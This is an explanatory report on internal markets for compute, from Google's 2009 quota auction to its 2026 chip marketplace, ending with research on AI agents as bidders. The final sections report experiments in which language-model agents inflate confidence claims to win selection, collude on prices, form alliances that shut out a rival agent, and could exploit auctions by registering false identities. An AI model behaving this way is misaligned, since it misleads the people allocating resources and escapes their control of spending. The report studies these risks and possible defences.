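A few years later, Google experimented with a market inside the company. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes how its engineering teams traded long-term quota for processors, memory and disk. The teams received budget dollars, an internal currency, and could buy quota from the company or from one another.

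Processors in one cluster are of little use to a team whose memory is in another, so teams bid for bundles of resources. A team could list several bundles that would suit it equally well, such as the same resources in any of three clusters, and state the most it would pay for one of them.

Google set a *reserve price*, or minimum, for each resource in each cluster by multiplying the resource's cost by a factor above 1 in crowded clusters and at or below 1 in quiet ones. A program then ran a simulated *clock auction*, starting at the reserve prices. It repeatedly worked out each team's cheapest acceptable bundle and raised the price of any resource for which demand exceeded supply. A team dropped out when its cheapest bundle cost more than its limit. The auction ended when no resource had excess demand.

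Suppose a unit of quota costs 4 credits to provide. A crowded cluster, East, has 10 units for sale at a reserve price of 6 credits each, and a quiet one, West, has 30 at a reserve price of 2. Three teams, A, B and C, each want 10 units. A can use either cluster and will pay up to 80 credits. B and C have built their software for East. B will pay up to 100 credits and C up to 75.

| Price in East and West | A wants | B wants | C wants |
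|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | West | East | East |
| 7 and 2 | West | East | East |
| 8 and 2 | West | East | nothing |

B pays 80 credits, A pays 20 and C gets nothing. C now has a reason to adapt its software, because the same quota in West costs only 20 credits. If C still values the quota at 75 credits, moving is worthwhile as long as adapting the software costs less than 55. Google didn't need to find out which teams could move cheaply.

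Stokely and colleagues had run six auctions when they wrote their paper. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, finding the prices took a few minutes. Most successful bids were for quota in underused clusters, and most of the quota that teams sold was in overused ones. Some large teams sold their quota at high prices and moved out of crowded clusters, while others paid a considerable premium to keep growing there. The company would have struggled to make these choices centrally, because it didn't know what each move would cost.

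Stokely and colleagues report significant improvements in utilization, but they had no comparison group of clusters without the auction. Google set reserve prices to push teams towards less busy clusters, so a fixed price list with the same price differences between clusters might have moved many of those teams too. The clock auction finds prices at which demand fits supply, but it isn't designed to find the allocation with the highest value. It might never finish if some teams buy and sell in the same bid, though the researchers thought this unlikely in practice.

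Teams also learned to anticipate prices. In the last three auctions, the median gap between what winners said they would pay and what they did pay fell from 0.9% to 0.25% and then 0.09%. Limits this close to the final price suggest that many teams were forecasting the price rather than reporting their true limits, which would often have been much higher, as B's is in the example. The centre can learn little from such forecasts about how much the quota was worth to each team. Some teams also looked for ways to profit by buying in one auction and selling in the next. Google responded by designing a sturdier budgeting process to discourage hoarding and overestimation.

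### Pooled credits at Google Brain

Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories until 2023, later had an internal market for chips. Each researcher received credits to buy chips at prices that rose and fell with demand, Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie told Bloomberg, whose report The Star ran as *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*. Goldie said some researchers pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday.

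Pooling let a small group run an experiment without asking a manager, even when no member had enough credits to run it alone. It also moved credits from people with no immediate use for them to people who had one. But a researcher with many friends could borrow more than a newcomer with a better idea. The price may also have risen for everyone else, since credits that would have sat unused overnight were now spent on chips.

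Google merged Brain with the more hierarchical DeepMind in 2023. Dai said the company still has a pool of compute for individual researchers, but that it shrinks when Google is training large models. These are recollections by two people who left, and they include no figures on prices or results. They show that researchers accepted a market with changing prices as a normal part of their work, whereas many PlanetLab users had not.

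### Why few organizations followed

Shneidman and colleagues thought the main obstacles to such markets lay outside the auction rules. An organization first has to agree on what it wants the market to achieve, such as getting the most valuable work done, protecting small projects or rewarding those who contribute machines. A market forces people to settle this question, which they can avoid with a queue or an informal arrangement.

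Users also have to put a value on their requests. Shneidman and colleagues ask what four hours of processor time are worth to someone a week before a major conference deadline. Users must also predict how much they will need, because they bid before running the job. If they bid for too little, the job may fail, and if they bid for too much, they are more likely to lose. Shneidman and colleagues suggested better forecasting tools and simpler bidding screens, but two decades later *Quota Marketplace* (2026) still describes bidding interfaces as under-researched.

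The third obstacle is the currency. Shneidman and colleagues doubted that invented money would ever work well and suggested using real money, which people already know how to value. They expected researchers to object to losing machine time to richer colleagues, but noted that research grants already have a similar effect. Inside a company, real money would come from departments' ordinary budgets, and a research team with no revenue might have little to bid with.

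Credits avoid that problem, but somebody has to decide who gets them. Mirage's administrators gave two local users twice as many credits as other projects, while Bellagio gave a site with 22 machines 22 times as many as a site with one. In a well-run auction, a unit that inflates its request for chips has to spend more credits, but it can still exaggerate its importance when the centre hands those credits out.

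## How does Google's internal market for training chips work?

Teams at Google use credits from administrators to buy access to AI training chips through the company's Quota Marketplace. *Quota Marketplace*, a 2026 paper by Balasubramanian Sivan and colleagues, most of them at Google, describes the system. It divides several hundred thousand chips, a double-digit percentage of Google's machine-learning fleet, among teams in all the company's business units. Several thousand people use it every day.

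Google still allocates other chips the older way, with planners assigning them to business units and teams for a quarter or half a year. Needs change faster than that, for instance before a conference deadline. Supply changes too, because new hardware arrives daily and Google sometimes takes chips back at short notice to serve a surge of customer traffic. A team that runs short mid-quarter has to ask its administrator for more, and the administrator has to find chips to take from somebody else.

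The marketplace sets new quotas about once a minute, so a team has no guarantee of keeping its chips. This would be unacceptable for a service that answers customers, but most training runs can save their work, stop and resume later.

### From market weights to chips

Company administrators give each business unit a *market weight*, which fixes its total purchasing power. An administrator in the business unit then gives each team an income in the unit's own credits, which the market converts into a common currency. If a business unit has weight *W* and issues *C* credits an hour, each credit is worth *W*/*C*. For example, if a business unit has a weight of 100 and issues 100 credits an hour, each credit is worth 1. If the unit doubles every team's income, each credit is worth 0.5 and no team can buy more than before.

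Researchers submit jobs as they did under the old system, and the jobs join their team's queue. An automated bidder goes down the queue in order of priority, estimates each job's cost and turns the total into a bid for each type of chip. A team can cap the price it will pay for a particular job. A dashboard shows everyone current prices and several months of price history, but most users leave the bidder on its default settings unless prices are volatile.

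Two rules limit what a team can bid. The first caps the bid at a multiple of the team's income, which stops it from saving credits for months and then spending them all at once. The second requires the team to be able to pay its bid for at least two hours. Suppose a team earns 10 credits an hour and its cap is five times its income. It can bid up to 50 credits an hour, but to bid the full 50 it needs 80 credits saved, on top of the 20 it will earn in those two hours.

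The market then finds the clearing price of each type of chip. Each team receives

chips = min(demand, bid/price)

so it gets what its jobs need or what its bid can buy, whichever is less. If there are enough chips for everyone, the price is zero. The market passes these quotas to the scheduler, which places the jobs on machines. Every five minutes, a separate program pays teams their income and charges them for the chips their jobs have occupied. If the market breaks down, the scheduler keeps using the last quotas it received.

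Business units also own some chips from before the marketplace existed, and their teams get priority on them. If a business unit owns 40 chips and buys 60 more from the shared supply at 1 credit each, it charges its teams 0.6 credits for each of the 100, which just covers the 60 credits it spent. A common drawback of this average-cost pricing is that the price can differ from the cost of an extra chip. A team choosing between this type of chip and one its business unit doesn't own sees prices of 0.6 and 1, although an extra chip of either type costs the business unit 1 credit.

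### What a larger request brings

Suppose three teams need 60, 40 and 50 chips and only 100 are available, as in the earlier example of proportional rationing. The teams bid 50, 30 and 20 credits, respectively.

| Case | Price | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs of 60, 40 and 50, bids of 50, 30 and 20 | 1.00 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| A claims to need 120 | 1.00 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
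| C gets 20 more credits and bids 40 | 1.20 | 41.7 | 25 | 33.3 |
| A gets 40 more credits and bids 90 | 1.25 | 60 | 24 | 16 |
| A bids 90 and claims to need 120 | 1.40 | 64.3 | 21.4 | 14.3 |

In the second row, A doubles its request, but the allocation stays the same because A's bid already limits it to 50 chips. Under proportional rationing, the same request gained A 17 extra chips.

An inflated request does change the allocation if the team has more credits than it needs. In the fourth row, A bids enough to get all 60 chips it needs, for 75 credits. If it claims to need 120, as in the last row, it gets four chips it doesn't need and pays at least 84 credits, because it has pushed up the price of the other 60. A has no reason to do this, but if it does by mistake, B and C lose chips.

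The third row matters most to a team leader. C gains 13.3 chips, 8.3 from A and 5 from B, without changing its request, because an administrator gave it more credits. Teams now have reason to exaggerate the importance of their work rather than the number of chips they need.

### The contest for credits

Sivan and colleagues see several advantages in allocating credits instead of chips. An administrator sets only one number for each team, whereas static planning requires a separate decision for every type of chip in every location. Credits also make it easier to compare what the organization got from two teams that used different hardware. And an administrator can help a team by issuing it more credits, without deciding which team's chips to take.

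They describe credits as "not zero-sum" for this last reason, but purchasing power is still zero-sum, because any chips C gains must come from other teams. The market only determines which teams lose them. If A, B and C belong to one business unit with a fixed market weight, C's extra 20 credits reduce the value of every credit the unit issues by a sixth, and the allocation is the same as in the table. A and B still have 80 credits between them but lose 13.3 chips. With hundreds of teams, each would lose so little that perhaps none would object, so lobbying for extra credits could be easier than lobbying for extra chips was.

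Doubling every team's income doesn't change the allocation, so an administrator who grants every request for more income achieves nothing. But teams that don't ask end up with a smaller share, just like units that report their needs honestly under proportional rationing.

*Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart* (Deng, Fikioris and colleagues, 2026) says that Google sets teams' credit budgets through top-down planning outside the market, based on long-term strategy and the prospect of profit. Leaders therefore still have to judge which work matters, with the same limited attention and the same advocates competing for it. A team with an unfashionable idea may find it no easier to get credits than it was to get chips. But once it has credits, it can run whatever it likes and save some by waiting until prices are low.

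Business units pay for their market weights in real dollars that they could otherwise spend on staff or equipment, so the head of a unit has a reason not to ask for more purchasing power than it needs. A team leader, however, gives up nothing by asking the head for a larger share of the unit's credits. Sivan and colleagues say that teams now rarely have to negotiate for extra capacity, but don't report how often it happens.

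The market also doesn't prevent interventions like Sergey Brin's, since an executive could simply give a favoured project more credits.

The market also doesn't determine how many chips go to training. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told Bloomberg that "every TPU has three suitors" inside Google, and that a speculative project is in a difficult position when it competes with a paying customer, the Los Angeles Times reported. When Google takes chips out of the marketplace to serve customers, the price rises and every team that is short of credits loses some chips. Suppose Google takes back 20 of the 100 chips in the first row of the table. The price rises to 1.25, and A, B and C each lose a fifth of their chips. The teams don't have to negotiate over who gives up chips, but they have no say in whether the customers needed them more.

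### What the price leaves out

Google runs one worldwide market for each type of chip. The market treats all chips of that type as interchangeable, although jobs often need them in one place or in a particular arrangement. Google considered a separate market for each location, but some locations had so few chips that prices would have been very volatile. In about 10% of cases, teams with enough quota still have to compete for chips in a specific location. In about 1%, enough chips are free but don't form the connected block that a job needs. For example, a 64-chip job may need a four-by-four-by-four cube.

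Setting a separate price for each location would reduce the first problem if flexible jobs could still move to wherever chips are cheap. Deng and colleagues designed a market that does this. In a small example, East and West have 50 chips each. Teams that can use only East bid a total of 70 credits, teams that can use only West bid 20, and flexible teams bid 40. Without the flexible teams, a chip would cost 1.4 credits in East and 0.4 in West. The flexible teams therefore go to West, which brings the bids there to 60 credits and raises the price to 1.2. None moves to East, because chips there still cost 1.4.

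Deng and colleagues prove that a market like this always has a solution, and that each team gets the same number of chips in every solution. Their proof also covers business units that own chips and teams that want only a limited number. They tested their method for finding prices on snapshots of Google's market for four generations of chips, and its errors shrank towards zero over 200 rounds of calculation. They say the method Google actually uses for flexible requests is simpler and has no such guarantee.

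The marketplace charges only for the training chips, and each chip comes with a proportional share of processors, memory, storage and network capacity. Google chose this because the chips are usually the bottleneck in training, and because a single price is easier to understand than prices for bundles. But this means the charge for a job doesn't reflect how much data it moves.

Quotas that change every minute interrupt jobs somewhat more often than static ones do, which is one reason for the two-hour rule. But a slow market leaves chips idle while jobs wait for their quotas. Sivan and colleagues put the loss from such delays at 1.3% of occupancy. Google recovered part of it by cutting the typical market round from 100 seconds to under 30.

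### What Google measured

Sivan and colleagues compared the marketplace with a conventional pool that had a similar number of chips of the same popular type, in the hundreds of thousands. On average, jobs occupied 93% of the chips in the marketplace and 75% in the conventional pool. *Opportunistic* jobs, which have no quota and run on leftover chips, occupied 5.67% of the marketplace and 33.5% of the conventional pool. If all these figures are shares of the whole pool, jobs with quota used about 87% of the chips in the marketplace and about 42% in the conventional pool.

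The difference is large, but Google made the comparison itself and didn't assign teams to the two pools at random. Work that can stop at any moment suits the marketplace better and is also the easiest to fill idle chips with. Some of the gap may come from teams in the conventional pool that hold chips ready for urgent work.

The fall in opportunistic use is also partly a result of how the market assigns chips. When a team in a static pool leaves its chips idle, another team's job can use them only opportunistically. In the marketplace, the next round allocates those chips to a team as quota, so the same job on the same chips counts as having priority. The change matters if teams with more credits are doing more important work, which the figures don't measure.

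Occupancy shows only that a job was holding a chip. A badly written program occupies a chip as fully as a good one, as does a job repeating work it lost when the market interrupted it. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) applies another Google measure, "ML Productivity Goodput", to the company's TPU fleet, but Sivan and colleagues don't report it for either pool. Even that measure couldn't show whether the marketplace ran the right experiments.

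Another gain came from chips that Google had previously kept in reserve. Some were spare capacity for surges in customer traffic, and others had arrived before the business unit that ordered them was due to start paying. Because the marketplace can return chips within minutes, Google could lend it both kinds. Over ten weeks, the borrowed chips always added at least about 25% to the marketplace's capacity. Most of this gain probably comes from being able to take chips back quickly, which doesn't require prices. Borg does much the same with idle capacity. In the marketplace, however, credits determine which teams get the borrowed chips.

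There is better evidence that prices changed what teams did. When Google added a new type of chip that could partly replace an older one, the new chip's price started very low because few programs could run on it. Teams heard about the low price through the dashboard, chat and email, and adapted their software. The price then rose almost to that of the old chip. In another case, Google added new chips to the marketplace and to a conventional pool at the same time, and teams in the marketplace filled theirs much sooner, although Google had made no general announcement there and had not told teams to move.

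### Four theorems

Sivan and colleagues also prove four theorems about a simplified market with one type of chip, a fixed shared supply and several rounds. Each team gets all its credits at the start and decides how to spend them. They compare this market with *chip-hour* rules, which track each team's use and let the team choose when to use its share. Their main example is Karma, in which a team can't offer more credits per chip when its work is urgent.

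The first theorem is that no chip-hour rule can guarantee each of *n* equal teams more than 1/*n* of its fair share over the whole period. Suppose four teams share four chips for four days. A wants all four chips on the first day and none afterwards, while the others want all four every day. An equal division would give each team four chip-days, so A should have every chip on the first day. But all four teams request the same amount that day, and the rule can't take their later demand into account, so A gets one chip and ends with a quarter of its fair share.

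In the market, each team starts with four credits. If everyone foresees what will happen, team A spends all its credits on the first day at a price of one credit per chip-day, and the other teams wait and pay the same price on later days, so each team gets four chip-days.

This comparison favours the market because its teams can foresee the future, which the chip-hour rule can't take into account. If A knows its own plans but the others spend one credit a day, the teams spend seven credits on the four chips on the first day, so the price is 1.75 credits per chip. A then gets about 2.3 chip-days, which is well below its fair share but still more than twice what it got under the chip-hour rule.

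The second theorem concerns *Pareto efficiency*, which means that no other allocation would make some team better off without making another worse off. Chip-hour rules can produce allocations that aren't Pareto efficient, even if a chip can have only two values, high and low. For example, teams A and B share two chips on Monday and Tuesday. Each chip is worth 10 to A on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, and the reverse for B. If both teams honestly ask for both chips every day, the rule gives each team one chip a day, and each gets a total value of 11. If A took both chips on Monday and B took both on Tuesday, each would get 20.

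Teams might ask for fewer chips on days that matter less to them, but that can waste chips. Suppose teams A and B share two chips, and the team that has used less gets first claim. On Monday, each chip is worth 4 to A and nothing to B. On Tuesday, each is worth 10 to either team. If A takes both chips on Monday, it gets 8 but loses both of Tuesday's chips to B. If it asks for nothing on Monday, it gets one chip on Tuesday, worth 10. So A asks for nothing on Monday, and both chips sit idle that day.

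The third theorem states that the market is always Pareto efficient, however much prices and values vary. To prove this, suppose another allocation made team A better off and no team worse off. At the market's prices, A's new chips would have to cost more than A spent, or A would have bought them already. For the same reason, the other teams' new chips would have to cost at least what those teams spent. The new allocation would then cost more in total than the old one, which is impossible because it consists of the same chips at the same prices.

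Pareto efficiency is a weak standard when someone outside the market decides who gets the credits. If a team with pointless work gets half of them, it can take half the chips, and the result may still be Pareto efficient because taking the chips away would leave that team worse off.

The fourth theorem guarantees each team a minimum share. A team that pays on average *f* times the overall average price gets at least 1/*f* of its fair share, so a team that pays 25% more than average gets at least 80%. At Google, the average price that teams paid over a long period varied less than daily prices did, and Sivan and colleagues see no reason why one team's needs should coincide strongly with high prices. But a team that works to the same conference deadlines as everyone else will tend to buy when chips are expensive.

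The results for the market assume that no team is large enough to affect the price, and that teams can estimate their future needs and prices and spend their credits accordingly. They also assume that teams together want at least as many chips as are available in every round. Because of the first assumption, the theorems don't prove that the market is strategy-proof, and Sivan and colleagues don't claim that it is.

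A large team can gain by asking for fewer chips than it wants, as it could at an ordinary clearing price. In the first row of the table of bids, A pays 50 credits for 50 chips. If it asks for only 40, the other two teams spend their 50 credits on the remaining 60 chips, so the price falls to 0.83 and A pays 33.3. A may be able to spend the 16.7 credits it saved on another type of chip that suits it equally well, in a market too large for A to affect the price. If the price there is 1, A ends up with 56.7 chips instead of 50. A team that buys 1% of the chips could gain almost nothing this way.

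### Two weaknesses

Sivan and colleagues describe two ways a hostile participant could exploit the marketplace, one of which arises because business units issue their own credits. A business unit with a weight of 100 might issue 1,000 credits an hour, each worth 0.1, and its teams might save 5,000 of them. If the business unit then issues only 100 an hour, each new credit is worth 1. If the market values old credits at the new rate, the saved credits are worth 5,000 instead of 500, although the business unit's market weight hasn't changed.

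The market could prevent this by recording the rate at which each credit was issued, but teams would then hold credits of many different values and struggle to tell what they could buy. It could instead reduce all saved balances when the rate changes, so that 5,000 old credits became 500 new ones. This would preserve the teams' purchasing power, but Sivan and colleagues expect complaints from teams that see most of their credits vanish because of a decision by the head of their business unit. They have not settled on a solution and see the problem as designing one that people can understand.

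The other weakness is that a team's bid affects the price even if its job never runs, while the team pays only for chips its jobs occupy. Suppose A, B and C bid 50, 30 and 20 credits as before, and a fourth team bids 25 for a job that the scheduler can't place. The price rises from 1 to 1.25 credits per chip, and A, B and C get 40, 24 and 16 chips. The fourth team's 20 chips go unused, and it pays nothing.

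Charging teams for their quota, whether or not they use it, would make such bids expensive. But honest teams would also pay for quota they couldn't use when the scheduler failed to find them chips in the right place or arrangement. These failures should become less common as Google combines the market with the scheduler. It has already moved the software that chooses a location for each job into the market, although a fault there can now affect more of the system.

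The market could instead use Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which would make a small job almost free if it displaced no other work. But users would then pay different prices for the same chips, which Sivan and colleagues think would be much harder to follow than one price for everyone.

Google relies on a policy that forbids teams from intentionally disrupting others. An employer can enforce such a rule more easily than a public market can, because it knows who its users are and can discipline them. But intent may be hard to prove when honest teams also submit jobs that the scheduler can't place. The policy also doesn't cover a team leader who overstates a project's importance to get more credits.

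## What changes when the requesting units are AI agents?

An AI agent that writes code or runs experiments uses compute at every step, and it can often start copies of itself that use more. Some software already requests compute on people's behalf. At Google, for example, an automated bidder turns a team's queue of jobs into bids. The team still owns the credits and bears the delays, so the rules for human teams apply with little change as long as the software does what the team wants.

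An agent with its own goals would be harder to govern. An agent trained only to finish as many tasks as possible might spend a team's credits freely. No organization appears to have deployed a market in which self-interested AI agents bid for its compute. The May 2026 survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* mentions agents bidding for token budgets only as a future direction. The evidence comes from experiments, many of them on models that newer ones have since replaced.

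### Do credits matter to an agent?

Payments discourage inflated requests only if the bidder has a goal of spending less, and a language model has that goal only if its instructions or training provide it.

*Diagon* (2026) describes an experimental market that makes balances matter by shutting down the agent with the smallest balance and copying the one with the largest at regular intervals. In a company, this would remove agents that waste credits, but it could also remove those that earn few credits for useful work.

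Researchers more often tell a model to maximize its profit. Shah, Zhu and colleagues did this with five models in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025). In each auction, three copies of a model received different values and each bid once. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so each copy's best bid was its own value, as under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments. The table shows the average gap between bid and value, as a percentage of the average value.

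| Bidder | Independent values | Related values |
|---|---|---|
| People (reconstructed from published experiments) | 5.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 10.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 53.1% |

People mostly bid too much in such auctions, while most of the models bid too little, which doesn't lower the price they pay and can lose them the auction. Some models did better in a simpler format, where the price rose in steps and bidders only had to decide whether to stay in. GPT-4o's average error fell from 10.7% to 0.8% in that format.

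Newer models have superseded all five. GPT-5-mini, the most recent and the only one that reasons at length before answering, was nearly perfect, so current models may bid well too, but a centre would have to test each one. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) ran 30 VCG auctions with each of two older Llama models. Llama 4 Scout always bid its exact value of 90, while only one of Llama 3.1 8B's 30 winning bids was truthful. In an earlier run, Scout's bids had looked less truthful because the researchers' program mistook a number in its reasoning for its bid.

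LLM agents also seem more likely to lie when lying can benefit them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested rules that assign places without payments. Agents mostly told the truth under two strategy-proof rules, where an agent cannot gain by lying. Under two other rules, some agents misreported and gained by it, though under one of those two, misreporting often left them worse off.

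*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) raises the more basic objection that VCG payments require each bidder to have one fixed valuation, whereas a model's preferences change with its prompt. An agent might value a block at 9 credits if its prompt mentions a deadline and at 5 if it mentions saving money. This is less of a problem when the agent bids for a team, because the team's valuation is the one that counts and a prompt that makes the agent bid something else is a mistake. For an agent with no such owner, it may be unclear what an honest bid would be.

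Even a mechanism designed to prevent inflated requests relies on assumptions about what the bidder wants. In *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to accept or reject jobs as they arrive. Its design ensures that claiming a longer duration or a larger need can never help a job get accepted. The owner of an accepted job pays the lowest value at which the network would have accepted it. In one simulation, the network achieved 97.8% of an upper bound on total value, compared with 89.0% for first come, first served. The proof that honest reporting is best assumes that the owner wants to maximize value minus payment and gets nothing from an unfinished job. An agent that ignores payments violates the first assumption, and one that can save its work and resume later may violate the second.

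### One agent, two names

The proof that VCG is strategy-proof assumes that every registered name is a separate bidder. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) points out that this assumption fails where bidders can freely create identities, as an agent that copies itself might be able to do.

Suppose two blocks of chips are for sale in an auction where each winner pays the value its presence takes from the other bidders. A rival's job needs both blocks and is worth 12 credits. An agent's job also needs both but is worth only 9. If both bid honestly, the rival wins. Now suppose the agent enters under two names, each bidding 12 for a single block. The centre compares their combined 24 credits with the rival's 12 and gives each name a block. Without the first name, the other bidders could have had 12 credits of value, and with it the second name still has 12. The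 first name therefore appears to take nothing from the others and pays nothing, and the same is true of the second.

| Agent's bids | Winner | Agent pays | Agent's gain | Value produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 for the pair, under one name | Rival | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 7 for each block, under two names | Agent | 10 | −1 | 9 |
| 8 for each block, under two names | Agent | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 12 for each block, under two names | Agent | 0 | 9 | 9 |

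Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) studied this manipulation in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*. Two separate units can do the same by colluding. If each values one block at 4.5 credits and both claim 12, they get the blocks free. But if one of them bids honestly, the other pays 7.5 credits for a block worth 4.5 to it. A single agent using two names doesn't run this risk because it controls both bids.

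False names help the agent here because one block alone is useless to the rival. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that false names can't help under VCG when additional items are worth less and less to the other bidders taken together. If the rival valued one block at 7 credits and the pair at 12, the agent would pay 7 under each name, a total of 14 for two blocks worth 9 to it. The danger is therefore greatest when rivals have jobs, such as large training runs, that need all their chips at once.

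Under a fair-share scheduler, an agent can also get more chips by registering under more names, and it could do this on a larger scale than a human team. If two agents each want all 100 chips, and one registers under nine names while the other uses one, the first gets 90.

### Defences against false names

An auction can be designed so that bidders gain nothing by using false names, but it may then lose much of the achievable value. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, any such auction of bundles may achieve no more than 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible value in the worst case, where *m* is the number of items. The limit is two thirds with two items and a tenth with 19. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) considers bidders who can also withdraw some of their names after seeing the result. Preventing gains from this requires even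 stricter rules.

An organization can instead control who registers, since it issues the accounts. The register has to record who controls each agent, because one party may control a swarm of individually valid identities, a threat listed in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could establish only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly one person for every 88 agents. Registration creates administrative work every time an agent starts a short-lived copy, and it doesn't stop two units with different owners from colluding.

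*Anduin* (2026) notes that deposits or fees can also make extra identities expensive. In the example, a fee of more than 9 credits for the second name would remove the agent's gain, but it would also stop an honest agent from starting a copy to do a job worth 5 credits.

Another defence is to make an agent divide its credits among its copies, as programs did in Spawn, and to reject any bid above a bidder's balance. The agent in the example gains only if it bids more than 7.5 credits under each name, so it would need more than 15 in total. With 10 credits, it could bid only 5 under each name and would lose to the rival. A richer agent could still cheat, and since it would pay nothing, it would keep its credits for next time.

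Dividing an agent's credits among its copies works better in a market like Google's, which allocates chips in proportion to bids, so two bids of 25 credits buy exactly as many chips as one bid of 50. It does disadvantage agents with a good reason to make copies, because one copy may run out of credits while another has some to spare. Letting copies transfer credits to each other would solve this without letting the agent spend more than it had to begin with.

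### Do agents bid separately?

Even agents with different owners may not decide independently. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested agents based on Google's Gemini Pro under a rule that shares a resource in proportion to bids. Suppose the whole resource is worth 2 credits to each of two agents. If they consider only the current round, each bids 0.5 credits, gets half the resource and makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but makes a profit of 0.9.

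Over repeated rounds, the agents learned to lower their bids together, but their prompt had explained that this would benefit everyone and told them to punish a rival that bid high. Agents told to maximize their immediate profit bid competitively. In larger groups, agents that could see only the total of the others' bids did not reach the cooperative outcome, which is a reason to publish prices but not individual bids.

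When everyone bids a fifth as much, the allocation doesn't change, so the immediate harm is small. But the price falls by 80%, and a centre that uses the price to decide how much hardware to buy will buy too little.

Other agents have colluded without a prompt suggesting it. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues had three sellers set prices for ten rounds and send each other messages. Prices rose or stayed high in 4 of 15 runs. Three of those four were among the five runs where the prompt encouraged a patient, long-term outlook. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) likewise found that sellers colluded more when they could exchange messages. GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though newer models have replaced both. More collusion often meant less profit for these sellers.

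Models can produce strange prices by trading badly, so a strange price doesn't prove collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of model agents converged on the competitive outcome less well than markets of people.

Bidders that use the same model can also harm the centre without communicating. Suppose the winner of an auction pays its own bid, and each of two agents bids 4 or 8 credits with equal probability. If they bid independently, the higher bid is 8 three times out of four, and the centre collects 7 on average. If the shared model makes them bid high or low at the same time, the centre collects 6 on average. Each agent still bids 4 and 8 equally often, so a test that examines one agent at a time finds nothing wrong. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) shows that no such test can detect the problem and reports the effect in real language-model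 agents.

### An alliance over GPU hours

Huang and colleagues also tested competition for compute directly. Agents A, B and C shared one GPU, and each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. Only 20 hours were available at a price they could afford, enough to finish two of the three jobs. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue.

In four of six trials, A moved C ahead of B after its first stage, and one reason in its logs was "Creating an ally". C favoured A in return in four trials. When these moves were free, A and C tended to use up the cheap hours between them, leaving B unable to finish. A fee of $80 per move made this less common.

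Huang and colleagues count B's exclusion as a failure, but by their numbers the alliance may have been better overall than strict queue order. In queue order, the three first stages would have taken 18 of the 20 cheap hours, and no agent could have afforded its second stage. The alliance was unfair to B, but it completed two jobs instead of none. A centre should therefore check whether an alliance reduces the total value of the work before banning it.

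### Inflated claims and low forecasts

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether agents request too much compute when they share a budget. The closest is *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used four agents based on small Qwen3 models from 2025 and two based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026. For each of 200 search queries, the six agents proposed material and reported their confidence in its relevance, from 0 to 1. A coordinator could select only two agents.

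When the agents learned that selection would benefit them, their average stated confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral request for the same figure, and 95.8% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. After Zhou and colleagues added a score that penalized inaccurate claims, the rise shrank to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so exaggerating by 0.1 may add a penalty of only 0.01, while crossing the cutoff brings the full benefit of selection. The Soviet bonus had the same weakness when forecasts also decided who got the chips.

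Deducting from each agent's score whatever it gained by being selected worked much better. When Zhou and colleagues did this and gave the agents a tool that calculated the expected score of each possible claim, only 2.1% crossed the cutoff, compared with 75.3% when agents had the same tool but faced only the accuracy penalty. Adding a VCG charge and credit for verified results reduced this to 0.8%.

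These corrections require the centre to know how much selection is worth to an agent. In simulations where the centre's estimate was wrong by 5%, the version with the VCG charge produced the honest allocation only 46.5% of the time, and the simpler version about 15%. A centre would probably make larger errors with an agent whose goals it doesn't understand.

When nothing depends on their forecasts, agents tend to ask for too little. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models forecast their own token use on 500 coding tasks. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since superseded. Every model systematically underestimated its use. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, so even the best forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation.

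An agent's token use varies even between runs of the same task. Across four runs, the largest used about twice as many tokens as the smallest on average, and in some cases up to 30 times as many. Agents also kept working on tasks they couldn't solve. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on tasks that every model failed than on tasks that every model solved.

The researchers let agents continue after exceeding their forecasts, whereas the scheduler on an academic cluster stops jobs that do this. If a centre stopped such agents, developers would have a reason to train or instruct agents to ask for more.

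Agents may also spend their budgets badly. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave each of six flagship models a single budget for six problems. When the budget was very tight, models most often missed problems they could have solved, because they had spent the budget on others. When it was less tight, they more often gave up after partial progress.

### What the centre can check

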